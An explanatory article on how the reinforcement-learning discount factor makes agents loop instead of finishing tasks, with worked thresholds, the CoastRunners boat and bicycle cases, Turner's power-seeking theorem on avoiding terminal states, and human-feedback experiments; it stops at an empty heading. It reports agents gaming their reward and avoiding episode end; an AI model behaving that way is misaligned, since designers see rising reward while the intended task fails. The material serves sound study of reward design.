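# How the discount factor affects looping and reward hacking in reinforcement learning

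## What are discount factors, episodes and looping reward hacks?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The reward is a number, and the designer decides which events produce it. An action can affect later rewards, so the designer must also choose how much those count. This is set by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

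Reward hacking is when an agent collects plenty of reward without doing what the designer wanted. Looping is one of its older forms. The agent finds a place where reward keeps coming, circles there, and never finishes its task. Most of the reward from such a loop comes from future rounds, so the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts, is a plausible cause of looping, and adjusting it is perhaps a way to prevent it.

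### A small world with rewards

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, has a small example in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent moves on a five-by-five board, and its state is the square it occupies. Its four actions are steps north, south, east and west. A step that would take it off the board leaves it in place and gives a reward of −1. Other steps give 0, except from two squares in the top row, A and B. Any action from A gives +10 and moves the agent to the bottom of the same column. Any action from B gives +5 and moves the agent two squares down.

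A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action in each state. On this board, a crude policy picks one of the four directions at random, and a better one moves the agent toward A. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards it receives. But we still have to define "better", because a policy produces a sequence of rewards, some soon and some late.

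### The return and the discount factor

The usual yardstick is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent collects from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. When outcomes are random, the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs. With γ = 0, only r₀ counts, so the agent is fully myopic and picks the action with the largest immediate reward. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. For values in between, the weights on later rewards shrink faster than most people expect.

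| Discount factor γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |

(The table treats the immediate reward as zero steps away, so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Sutton and Barto count the immediate reward as one step away, which shifts every weight by a single step. They also call γ the "discount rate", an awkward name, since a higher γ means that later rewards lose less.)

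The last column comes from the return of an agent that receives +1 at every step forever, which is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, this return is 10, the same as receiving ten points immediately. People therefore read 1/(1−γ) as the effective horizon, the number of future steps that still weigh noticeably. This is a rule of thumb, because the weights shrink gradually. At γ = 0.99, the steps beyond the hundredth still hold more than a third of the total weight. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the horizon by ten, whereas the larger increase from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by only five.

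On the board, a square's value can differ from its immediate reward because the value also includes later, discounted rewards. Under the random policy with γ = 0.9, A has a value of 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10, because the agent lands on the bottom row and will probably bump into the edge. B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward of 5, because from the landing square the chance of reaching A or B again outweighs the risk of bumping into the edge.

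Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, compares discounting with inflation. If prices rise by 1 per cent a year, a dollar next year buys about 99 per cent of what a dollar buys now. Farahmand also lists the discount factor, γ, as one of the five components that define a discounted decision problem, along with the states, the actions, the rewards and the rules for moving between states. Changing γ can change which behaviour is best, so a designer who lowers it may be setting the agent a different problem, even if the rewards stay the same.

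### Why finishing has a price

Many tasks are divided into separate runs, or episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as checkmate or the maze's exit, or when it hits a time limit. In an episodic task, the agent gets no further reward after reaching the goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* formalizes this by treating the terminal state as one that the agent can never leave and where every further reward is 0. A continuing task has no terminal state, so the agent can keep collecting rewards forever. In that case, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum of the rewards finite.

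Sutton and Barto's gridworld is a continuing task, which means it has no end point. With γ = 0.9, the best policy loops through A forever, collecting +10 every five steps. This loop isn't a reward hack, because the agent has no task to finish.

Now suppose a designer wants the agent to reach A and stop. Arriving at A brings +10 and ends the episode, while B works as before. The agent can step through B, walk two squares back up and step through it again, earning +5 every three steps. With γ = 1, three rounds earn 15 points, and the 10 points at A are still available afterwards. But the agent never has a reason to collect them, because ending the episode means giving up all the reward it could still earn by continuing.

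A time limit caps how much the agent can gain by looping. If every episode stops after 30 steps, the agent gets at most ten rounds from B, and an agent that can track time does best by leaving B just early enough to reach A before the episode ends. Loops are most attractive when the time limit is long or absent.

A small change to the rewards can reverse an agent's incentive. In an exercise set by Farahmand, an agent has to reach a goal, the episode ends there, and γ is 1. In one version, each step short of the goal brings −1 and the goal brings 0, so the agent does best to hurry. Adding 1 to every reward makes ordinary steps worth 0 and the goal worth +1, so a slow route earns as much as a fast one. Adding 1 again, which goes beyond the exercise, makes each ordinary step worth +1, and an agent that never reaches the goal then earns more than any agent that does. This happens because the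 agent collects the added reward only until the episode ends. In a continuing task with γ below 1, the same additions would raise the value of every policy equally and leave the best one unchanged.

Designers sometimes use this on purpose. In a classic exercise, the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. It gets +1 for each step without a fall, and a fall ends the episode, so the designer wants the agent to prolong the episode. The same incentive causes problems when the agent earns reward at each step but completing the task ends the episode.

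Discounting can also give an agent a reason to finish quickly when the rewards alone do not. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a hypothetical robot that earns +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement, because escaping after ten steps gives the same return as escaping after ten thousand. With γ at 0.9, an escape reward ten steps away is worth 0.35, while one a hundred steps away is worth 0.00003. Discounting therefore favours finishing early in a task whose only reward comes at the end. If there are also rewards along the way, this argument is not enough to show that finishing early is better.

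### Reward hacking and two famous loops

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behaviour, describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. This definition involves both the reward the agent collects and its task performance, which is how well it does what the designer wanted. An agent that has learned badly scores low on both, while a reward hacker scores high on reward and low on the task. Anyone who watches only the hacker's reward curve will therefore think that training is going well.

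Designers could avoid much of this by rewarding only the final result. A chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces but lose the game, so Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only the win. But final results can be too rare to learn from. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that agents complete so rarely that a reward for completion alone would teach them nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which increases with smaller achievements such as killing monsters. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. Many loops arise from shaping reward, which is extra reward that a designer adds to guide an agent towards a goal.

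The bicycle is the older of the two standard cases. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on each lap. Circles of a certain radius are also physically very stable on a bicycle, so circling helped the agent balance too.

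Randløv and Alstrøm reported that the bicycle circled the start, but later papers often say it circled the goal, as *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does. The difference matters because a bicycle circling the goal at a constant distance never gets any nearer to it, so it would earn no reward for approaching. Circling the start earned reward because the bicycle approached the goal during part of each lap and wasn't penalized for moving away during the rest.

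The second case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* in December 2016. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the agent's reward, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

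That last detail shows that circling earned the agent more reward than finishing, so more training would not have cured the habit. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from racing to going in circles. The layout of the course mattered as much as the reward. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to get it to follow the path, unless the items reappear. They think the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon. They also report a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which regenerate their shields. The agents learned to repeatedly let the shields recover and shoot them down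 again, even though they could have finished the enemy off.

The agents in the bicycle, boat and StarCraft examples had each found a sequence of actions that they could repeat for a net gain in reward, which researchers call a positive circuit. None of these accounts includes a test with a different discount factor. With γ = 0.5, the boat would give almost no weight to a target ten steps away, and even less to the later laps that make looping so rewarding. But the same γ would also shrink the reward at the finish line, which is often further off than the next target, so it is unclear whether a lower discount factor would stop the looping.

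## When does looping pay more than finishing, and which way does the discount factor push?

An agent that has learned perfectly follows the policy with the highest return, so it loops whenever looping has a higher return than finishing. Changing the discount factor γ affects these two returns differently. Lowering it can make finishing the better choice in some tasks and looping the better choice in others, depending on the order in which the rewards arrive.

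Unless a source is named, the numbers in these examples are original calculations from the formula for the return. They apply to an agent that finds the exact best policy, which real agents only approximate.

### A loop beside the goal

The term "positive circuit" comes from *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) and means any loop whose rewards add up to more than zero per round.

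A loop that gives a reward of r at every step has a return of r/(1−γ), by the same sum that gave the effective horizon. At γ = 1 this sum grows without limit, while the reward for reaching a goal is finite, however large the designer makes it. Knox and Stone therefore conclude that in an episodic task with a positive circuit, the best policy at γ = 1 never reaches the goal. Below 1 the loop's return is finite but can still be large. In their example, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step has a return of about 50 at γ = 0.99.

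Now put the goal right beside the loop. On its next step, the agent can take a bonus of 10, which ends the episode, or it can stay in a loop that pays 1 per step. Looping wins when

1/(1−γ) > 10, which means γ > 0.9

For a bonus B, the threshold is 1 − r/B. With r = 1, the threshold is 0.99 for a bonus of 100 and 0.999 for a bonus of 1,000, so a designer who wants a high discount factor needs a very large bonus.

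The agent could also loop for a while and finish later. Waiting one step earns 1 but reduces the bonus from 10 to 10γ, a loss of 10(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 the loss is only 0.5, so waiting is better. The agent faces the same choice at every later step, so it keeps waiting and never collects the bonus. At γ = 0.8 the loss is 2, more than the 1 earned by waiting, so the agent finishes at once.

Researchers have published similar inequalities for adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. One common version of this reward is never negative.

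Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, assume a perfect discriminator, which gives a reward R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can either finish and earn R, or alternate forever between a wrong action, which earns 0, and a right one, which earns R. The loop is worth γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1−γ²). This is at least as good as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ is at least about 0.618. The length of the expert's path doesn't matter, because both options share all the earlier steps. If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, the loop is worth −R/(1+γ), which is negative at every discount factor, so finishing is always better.

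A threshold of 0.618 corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps. Designers usually choose a γ of 0.9 or more, so they would have to make the agent very short-sighted to prevent this loop.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through a similar example with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent can instead step back from state 2 to state 1, which gives almost no reward because the expert never does it, and then repeat the rewarded move from 1 to 2. Finishing directly is better only if the reward for the move from 1 to 2 is less than (1−γ²)/γ times the reward for the final move. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 2 per cent of the final reward. The best possible discriminator in this example gives rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 for the two moves, a ratio of 63 per cent, so looping is much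 better. With these rewards, finishing is better only when γ is below about 0.73.

Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that the method can reproduce the expert's behaviour only at certain values of γ, which depend heavily on the task. This limits any advice to use a particular discount factor. Two very similar loops have thresholds of 0.62 and 0.73, while the loop beside a bonus of 10 has a threshold of 0.9. Both published thresholds also come from arithmetic on idealised examples, not from training runs at different discount factors.

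### What a time limit changes

Suppose the loop still gives a reward of 1 per step and the bonus is still 10, but every episode stops after 30 steps. If γ is above 0.9, an agent that knows how many steps remain does best to loop for 29 steps and complete the task on the last one. With γ = 1, it collects 39 points. The threshold is still 0.9 because, as long as there is a step to spare, delaying the bonus by one step gains 1 and loses 10(1 − γ), the same as without a time limit.

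An agent that cannot observe the time step cannot plan to loop until just before the episode ends and then finish. If it always takes the same action beside the goal, it either collects 10 points immediately or loops until the episode stops. With a limit of 10 steps or fewer, looping never earns more than finishing. With a limit of 15 steps, looping earns more when γ is above about 0.94. With 30 steps, the threshold is about 0.905, almost the same as with no limit.

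Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small problem in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. Each further step in the trap gives a reward of −1. An agent that knows how much time remains can learn to wait and jump on the last step, while one that doesn't know can do no better than never jumping.

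They also trained agents on simulated-robot tasks, some of which give a bonus at each step for staying alive. With γ = 1, an agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. This is weak evidence about the discount factor, although the behaviour looks like a positive circuit. Agents without a clock often learned badly at γ = 1, because the same position led to very different returns depending on how much time remained. Poor learning, rather than the incentive to loop, may therefore explain some of the odd behaviour.

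### A loop that begins with a loss

Leaving the goal often costs something before it pays. Suppose that an agent has reached the end of a path. It can stop, which earns nothing more, or turn back. Turning back costs 1 per step for three steps and then earns 1 per step for twenty. The return from turning back is

−1 − γ − γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … + γ²²

At γ = 1 this sum is +17, so turning back is better than stopping. At γ = 0 only the first loss counts, and the return is −1. The sum is zero at about γ = 0.795, and the agent turns back only when γ is above that value. If the agent can repeat the same round of three losses and twenty gains indefinitely, the return is the sum above divided by 1−γ²³. This divisor is positive for γ < 1, so it doesn't change the sign of the return, and the threshold stays the same.

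In this kind of task, a lower discount factor deters looping. The losses from looping all come before the gains, so lowering γ shrinks every gain by a larger factor than any loss. There is therefore a single threshold for γ, and looping is worth less than finishing at every value below it. Agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans face a real version of this choice between looping and finishing.

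More generally, let turning back cost c per step for m steps and then earn g per step for n steps. It beats stopping when

gγᵐ(1−γⁿ) > c(1−γᵐ)

If the gains last a long time, γⁿ is close to zero and the condition simplifies to γᵐ > c/(c+g). When the gain per step equals the loss per step, the agent turns back only if a reward m steps away keeps more than half its value. With three steps of losses, γ must exceed 0.794, almost the same threshold as with twenty steps of gains. The threshold is 0.5 for one step of loss, 0.933 for ten and 0.977 for thirty.

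So the length of the loss matters much more than the length of the gain. A loop that starts with thirty bad steps stops having a higher return than finishing after γ falls only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.97. A loop that starts with one bad step keeps its advantage until γ falls to 0.5, and a loop with no initial loss has a higher return than stopping for 0 at every discount factor.

### When a lower discount factor backfires

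In the next example, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, starting immediately, for as long as it stays in the loop. If it leaves, it receives nothing for four steps, then a bonus of 20 on the fifth, when the episode ends. The discounted return from looping is 1/(1−γ), as before. The discounted return from finishing is 20γ⁴, because the bonus is delayed by four steps.

| Discount factor γ | Return from looping | Return from finishing | Better choice |
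|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | Looping |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 | Finishing |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 | Finishing |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 13.1 | Finishing |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 16.3 | Looping |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 19.2 | Looping |

Finishing gives a higher return than looping only when γ is between about 0.59 and 0.93. The agent loops above that range because it gives so much weight to the loop's later rounds, and below it because the bonus is too far away to matter. Looping for a while and then leaving does not help at any γ, since its return always lies between the two returns in the table.

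A designer could easily miss that any discount factor between 0.6 and 0.9 would stop the agent from looping. After seeing it loop at γ = 0.99 and again at 0.5, they may decide that the discount factor is irrelevant.

There may also be no discount factor that makes the agent prefer finishing. In this example, finishing is most attractive relative to looping at γ = 0.8, and if the bonus is below about 12.2, the agent loops at every discount factor. The required bonus grows quickly with the number of steps to the goal. A goal reward that arrives on the hundredth step has to be at least 270 times the loop's reward per step, and at that minimum, finishing is as good as looping only when γ is almost exactly 0.99.

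On the five-by-five board from Sutton and Barto's textbook, no discount factor makes finishing worth more than looping. Suppose again that arriving at square A ends the episode with +10, while looping through square B earns +5 every three steps. From the square where the agent lands after B, walking to A takes four steps, so the loop is worth 5γ²/(1−γ³) and finishing is worth 10γ³. The loop is worth more at every γ above 0, although only narrowly around γ = 0.63. If the bonus for reaching A were 11, the agent would finish at a small range of discount factors.

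Some authors even treat looping as the typical fault of an agent with too low a discount factor. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes a "distracting" task in which an agent can stay at the start and earn a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk to a state H steps away that gives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1−γ), so staying wins when ε > γᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the agent stays at the start for any γ below about 0.955. Raising the discount factor fixes this because the task is continuing, so the distant state keeps giving rewards after the agent arrives.

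Denis suggests that the boat in CoastRunners can also be seen as an agent whose discount factor was too low. OpenAI's scores are evidence against this reading because circling earned more than completing the course could have. A higher discount factor would therefore have favored circling even more. Still, it is hard to see how a lower one would have made the boat race. A boat that discounted future rewards more heavily would have gone for the nearest target, which was often in the lagoon.

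### Costs instead of rewards

Many robotics problems have costs, such as time or energy, and no reward for reaching the goal, so the best policy is the one with the lowest total cost. Without discounting, a loop in which every step has a positive cost has an infinite total cost, so the agent always goes to the goal if it can get there. Discounting can make the loop's total cost lower than the cost of reaching the goal, in which case the agent's best policy is to keep looping.

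*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at square 0 and has its goal at square 5. It can move one square forward or back, and a step back from square 0 leaves it where it is. A step from square x has a cost of x + 1, so the cost per step rises as the robot approaches the goal. Once there, it can stop and incur no further cost.

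Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 without discounting. Staying at square 0 costs 1 per step forever. With discounting, the cost of staying is 1/(1−γ), and the robot never sets out if

1/(1−γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

The robot does better by bumping into the wall forever than by walking to the goal for every γ above 0 and below about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, staying has a return of −10 and walking has a return of −11.4. At γ = 0.95, the returns are −20 for staying and −13.1 for walking, so the robot goes to the goal. Bumping into the wall forever is also a loop, and in this example only a higher discount factor stops it.

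Georgiev and colleagues also prove more generally that if a problem has a route to the goal and a possible cycle, some choice of costs and discount factor makes the best discounted policy go round the cycle and never reach the goal. Because the proof lets one choose the costs as well as the discount factor, it shows that such looping can occur but not that it is common. They acknowledge that choosing γ carefully, as close to 1 as possible, might avoid the problem, but they regard discounting as a heuristic and prefer to minimise the real cost.

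To prevent looping, a designer should therefore raise the discount factor when the task uses costs, and often lower it when the task uses rewards. Adding a large enough constant turns every cost into a reward, but the distinction still matters in an episodic task, where adding a constant can change the best policy, as it did in Farahmand's exercise.

Adding c to every reward in an episode that lasts T steps adds

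c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ)

to its return, or simply cT when γ = 1. A positive c therefore favours longer episodes, and a negative c favours shorter ones.

The corridor shows how large the effect can be. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for each step, staying at square 0 earns 0 reward, while walking to the goal still gives a negative return. The robot then stays at every γ above 0, including γ = 1. If the designer subtracts 1, staying becomes worse relative to walking, and the robot sets out at any γ above about 0.855, down from 0.916.

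A lower discount factor reduces the advantage that a constant per-step reward gives to very long episodes. At γ = 0.99, a reward of +1 per step has a discounted total of 9.6 over 10 steps and 63.4 over 100 steps, so the agent has a strong incentive to prolong the episode. At γ = 0.5, the total is almost exactly 2 in both cases. But even at a very low γ, the agent still gains by delaying the end by one step when the end is near. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test tasks, includes a three-state task in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a terminal state. At every γ above 0, the best policy is to prolong the episode when every reward is +1 and to end it when every reward is −1.

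Designers often add such a constant deliberately, as in the pole-balancing exercise. *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on robot locomotion, gives a fixed positive reward at every time step to discourage the robot from ending the episode early. But the size of the bonus matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated two-legged walker. When the trained walkers were scored without the bonus, those trained with a bonus of 1 did best. With no bonus, the learning algorithm had trouble finding even a basic walking gait, and with a bonus of 5 it exploited the bonus at the expense of the other parts of the reward.

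Designers can also add a constant to the reward by accident. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that imitation learning programs commonly assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. If the learned reward is always positive before then, it acts as a bonus for survival, however the discriminator scores the agent's actions. A similar problem affects rewards learned from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses a case in which the learned function fits the preferences equally well with any constant added, so the data don't determine the constant. If episodes can differ in length, whether the agent gets a higher return by finishing may depend on this arbitrary constant.

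### The best policy as the discount factor approaches 1

Comparing looping with finishing step by step resolves the apparent contradiction between the examples. The table shows how much more the agent earns at each step by looping than by finishing. In the corridor, "looping" means staying at square 0.

| Example | Reward from looping minus reward from finishing | Looping wins when |
|---|---|---|
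| Bonus of 10 beside the loop | −9, then +1 forever | γ is above 0.9 |
| Turning back at a loss | −1 for 3 steps, then +1 for 20 steps | γ is above 0.795 |
| Bonus of 20 on the fifth step | +1 for 4 steps, −19, then +1 forever | γ is below 0.59 or above 0.93 |
| Corridor with costs | 0, +1, +2, +3, +4, then −1 forever | γ is below 0.916 |

Whether looping or finishing has the higher return depends on the first nonzero difference between their rewards when γ is very low, and on the long run of later differences when γ is close to 1. A lower discount factor therefore deters looping when looping is worse at first and better later, and encourages it in the opposite case. Each change of sign in the differences allows at most one threshold value of γ, by Descartes' rule of signs for polynomial roots. The differences for the distant bonus change sign twice, which is why finishing has the higher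 return only in a middle range of γ.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some γ* below 1, it is best from every state at all discount factors from γ* up to but not including 1. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one such policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this classical theorem and adds the consequence that one can divide the discount factors from 0 up to 1 into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. For the distant bonus, there are three segments, and the last begins at about 0.93.

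Looping is Blackwell-optimal when the bonus of 10 lies beside the loop, when turning back brings three losses and twenty gains, and when the bonus of 20 arrives on the fifth step. In each case, an agent that gives enough weight to the future loops, and raising γ towards 1 only makes looping more certain. In the corridor, going to the goal is Blackwell-optimal.

A γ close to 1 also leads the agent to the goal when reaching it brings the only reward, as with the maze robot. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a Blackwell-optimal policy then has the highest possible chance of success and, among the policies with that chance, takes the shortest path. But a much lower γ can make the agent accept a smaller chance of success in exchange for a shorter path.

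"Optimal" in this definition refers only to reward. Denis calls a discount factor "myopic" if it lies below the point where the Blackwell-optimal policy becomes optimal, and measures an agent's regret against that policy. This is sensible for the distracting task, where the agent should walk to the higher-reward state. But by the same standard, an agent that takes the bonus of 10 and ends its episode at γ = 0.8 is short-sighted, even though it has done exactly what the designer wanted. Denis does recognise that people ultimately judge a policy by whether it does what they wanted.

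The thresholds are also less exact in training than in theory. Near a threshold, the two options have almost the same return, so a small learning error can lead the agent to choose the worse one. Denis tested this with a distracting task whose threshold was about 0.847. With γ less than a ten-billionth above the threshold, all five runs settled on the nearby small reward, after an average of 26 billion steps. With γ = 0.85, all five found the better policy. The two sets of runs also used different error tolerances, so γ may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer who relies on the discount factor to stop a loop should leave some margin between it and the threshold.

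### Do far-sighted agents generally avoid terminal states?

In all these examples, someone has chosen the rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers many possible reward functions and proves that, in a certain sense, most of them give a far-sighted agent a reason to avoid any particular terminal state.

The theorem applies to optimal policies in problems with finitely many states and actions. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, which corresponds to γ = 1. Its reward depends on the state it is in. If it enters a terminal state, it stays there and receives that state's reward at every step.

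To define "most", Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. If the agent can reach at least one state besides the terminal one where it could stay forever, at least as many shuffles favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in the terminal state. If it can reach two or more such states, the reverse statement is false.

Suppose an agent can reach ten states in which it could stay forever, one of them terminal, and each has a different reward. With γ = 1, delay doesn't matter, so the agent does best by ending up in the terminal state only if that state has the highest reward. If the rewards are shuffled among the ten states, this is true in one shuffle out of ten, and in the rest the agent does better to go elsewhere. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state.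 Most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

Here the agent avoids ending the episode because continuing keeps more states within reach, and one of them probably gives more reward than the terminal state. Unlike in a positive circuit, the agent need not have found a repeated source of reward near the goal.

The proof does not cover discount factors just below 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work how often a given choice is optimal there, and only conjecture that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to seek power by accumulating resources. Another of their results holds at every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. At γ = 0, the advantage of having more options later can disappear. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a path with few later options and a path with many.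 If the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each path is equally likely to be best for a fully myopic agent, because only the next state's reward counts.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the discount factor affects which actions give an agent more power (roughly, its average ability to achieve many different goals). It suggests that short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate short-term power, and Blackwell-optimal agents long-term power. A lower discount factor may therefore change which options an agent keeps open without removing its incentive to keep some open.

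For a particular task, the theorem is only a rough guide. Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also note that trained agents are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. The theorem also allows a terminal state to have any reward, but in an ordinary episodic task the reward after the end is always 0. An agent that can earn a positive average reward forever by continuing therefore always does better to avoid the end at γ = 1. If every step has a negative reward, as in the corridor, the agent always does better to reach the end.

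## What happened when people trained agents at different discount factors?

The thresholds so far come from calculations with invented rewards. Knox and Stone tested the discount factor with rewards from real people. Different groups of people trained agents on the same task, with a different value of γ for each group. Each trainer watched the agent move and pressed one key to praise it (+1) or another to punish it (−1). The agent received no other reward.

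People press keys only now and then, and always slightly late, so Knox and Stone used TAMER, a method they had published in 2009, to turn the key presses into a usable reward. TAMER credits each press to the agent's recent actions and builds a reward model, which predicts how much praise or punishment the trainer would give for any action in any state. The original TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so it is fully myopic. In the new experiments, the agents maximised their return from the predicted rewards, with γ set anywhere from 0 to 1.

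### Why praise creates loops

A circuit is positive if the agent gets even slightly more praise than punishment per round, and trainers tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Over the whole experiment, 69.8 per cent of the feedback was praise. Knox and Stone also checked two of their own earlier studies, in which 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught one to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

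Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found the same bias when untrained people taught a simulated robot. They suggest that people may use praise to motivate the learner. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, treats praise only as reward.

Trainers can create positive circuits without a general bias towards praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path into a house and keep out of the garden on a board of nine squares. Trainers responded to every possible move on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1). The average response was −0.03, so reward and punishment were nearly balanced, but the feedback from 38 of the 39 people contained a positive circuit for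 a learner with γ = 0.99.

Most trainers used one of two strategies. Sixteen rewarded the dog for any step along the path, including steps away from the house, so the dog could earn reward at every step by walking back and forth. Another 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, which also creates a loop. A dog on the last square before the house can go in and receive praise of 0.5. It can also step into the garden for a scolding, step back onto the path further down, and walk up to where it was, earning praise for three correct moves. Each round of this loop brings a net reward of 1.

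By this report's own calculation from these values, looping has a higher return than entering the house when γ is above about 0.74, or above about 0.83 if entering earns treats worth 1. The loop starts with a loss, so a lower discount factor deters it. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on some of the same experiments, also notes that such circuits mislead a learner only if its discount factor is high enough.

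### The mountain car

For their first experiment, Knox and Stone reused the feedback from the 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a standard task in which a car must accelerate back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. They built a fixed reward model from each person's feedback and trained new agents on it at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes, which ended when the car reached the goal or after 400 steps. Knox and Stone measured task performance over the last 500 episodes.

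At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible task performance, with the car failing to reach the goal within 400 steps in every episode. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 reward models led to the same result.

Agents that did badly at the task had still learned to collect reward, since all 19 models gave them more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of the models, every discount factor that led to the worst possible task performance brought in more reward than any discount factor that led to better performance. The other three broke this pattern by 15 per cent or less. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each one repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out. Agents at γ = 1 had generally performed well at the start of training, but their performance later collapsed because further training made them better at collecting praise.

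The results at the two extremes do not depend much on the learning algorithm. At γ = 0, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest predicted reward. At γ = 1, repeating any circuit with positive total reward forever is among the best policies, if the agent can do so. Knox and Stone acknowledge that a different algorithm might have found a policy with more reward at values in between, so the result at 0.99 is a little less certain.

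They also point out the more serious problem that all 19 people had trained a fully myopic agent. Someone training such an agent learns to praise each good step, whereas someone training a far-sighted agent might, for example, save their praise for the goal. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a designer raises γ on feedback that people gave to a myopic agent, but not whether people could have trained the car successfully at γ = 0.99 from the start. Its advantage is that each reward model stayed the same at every discount factor, so changes in the trainers' reactions can't explain the decline.

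### The grid world

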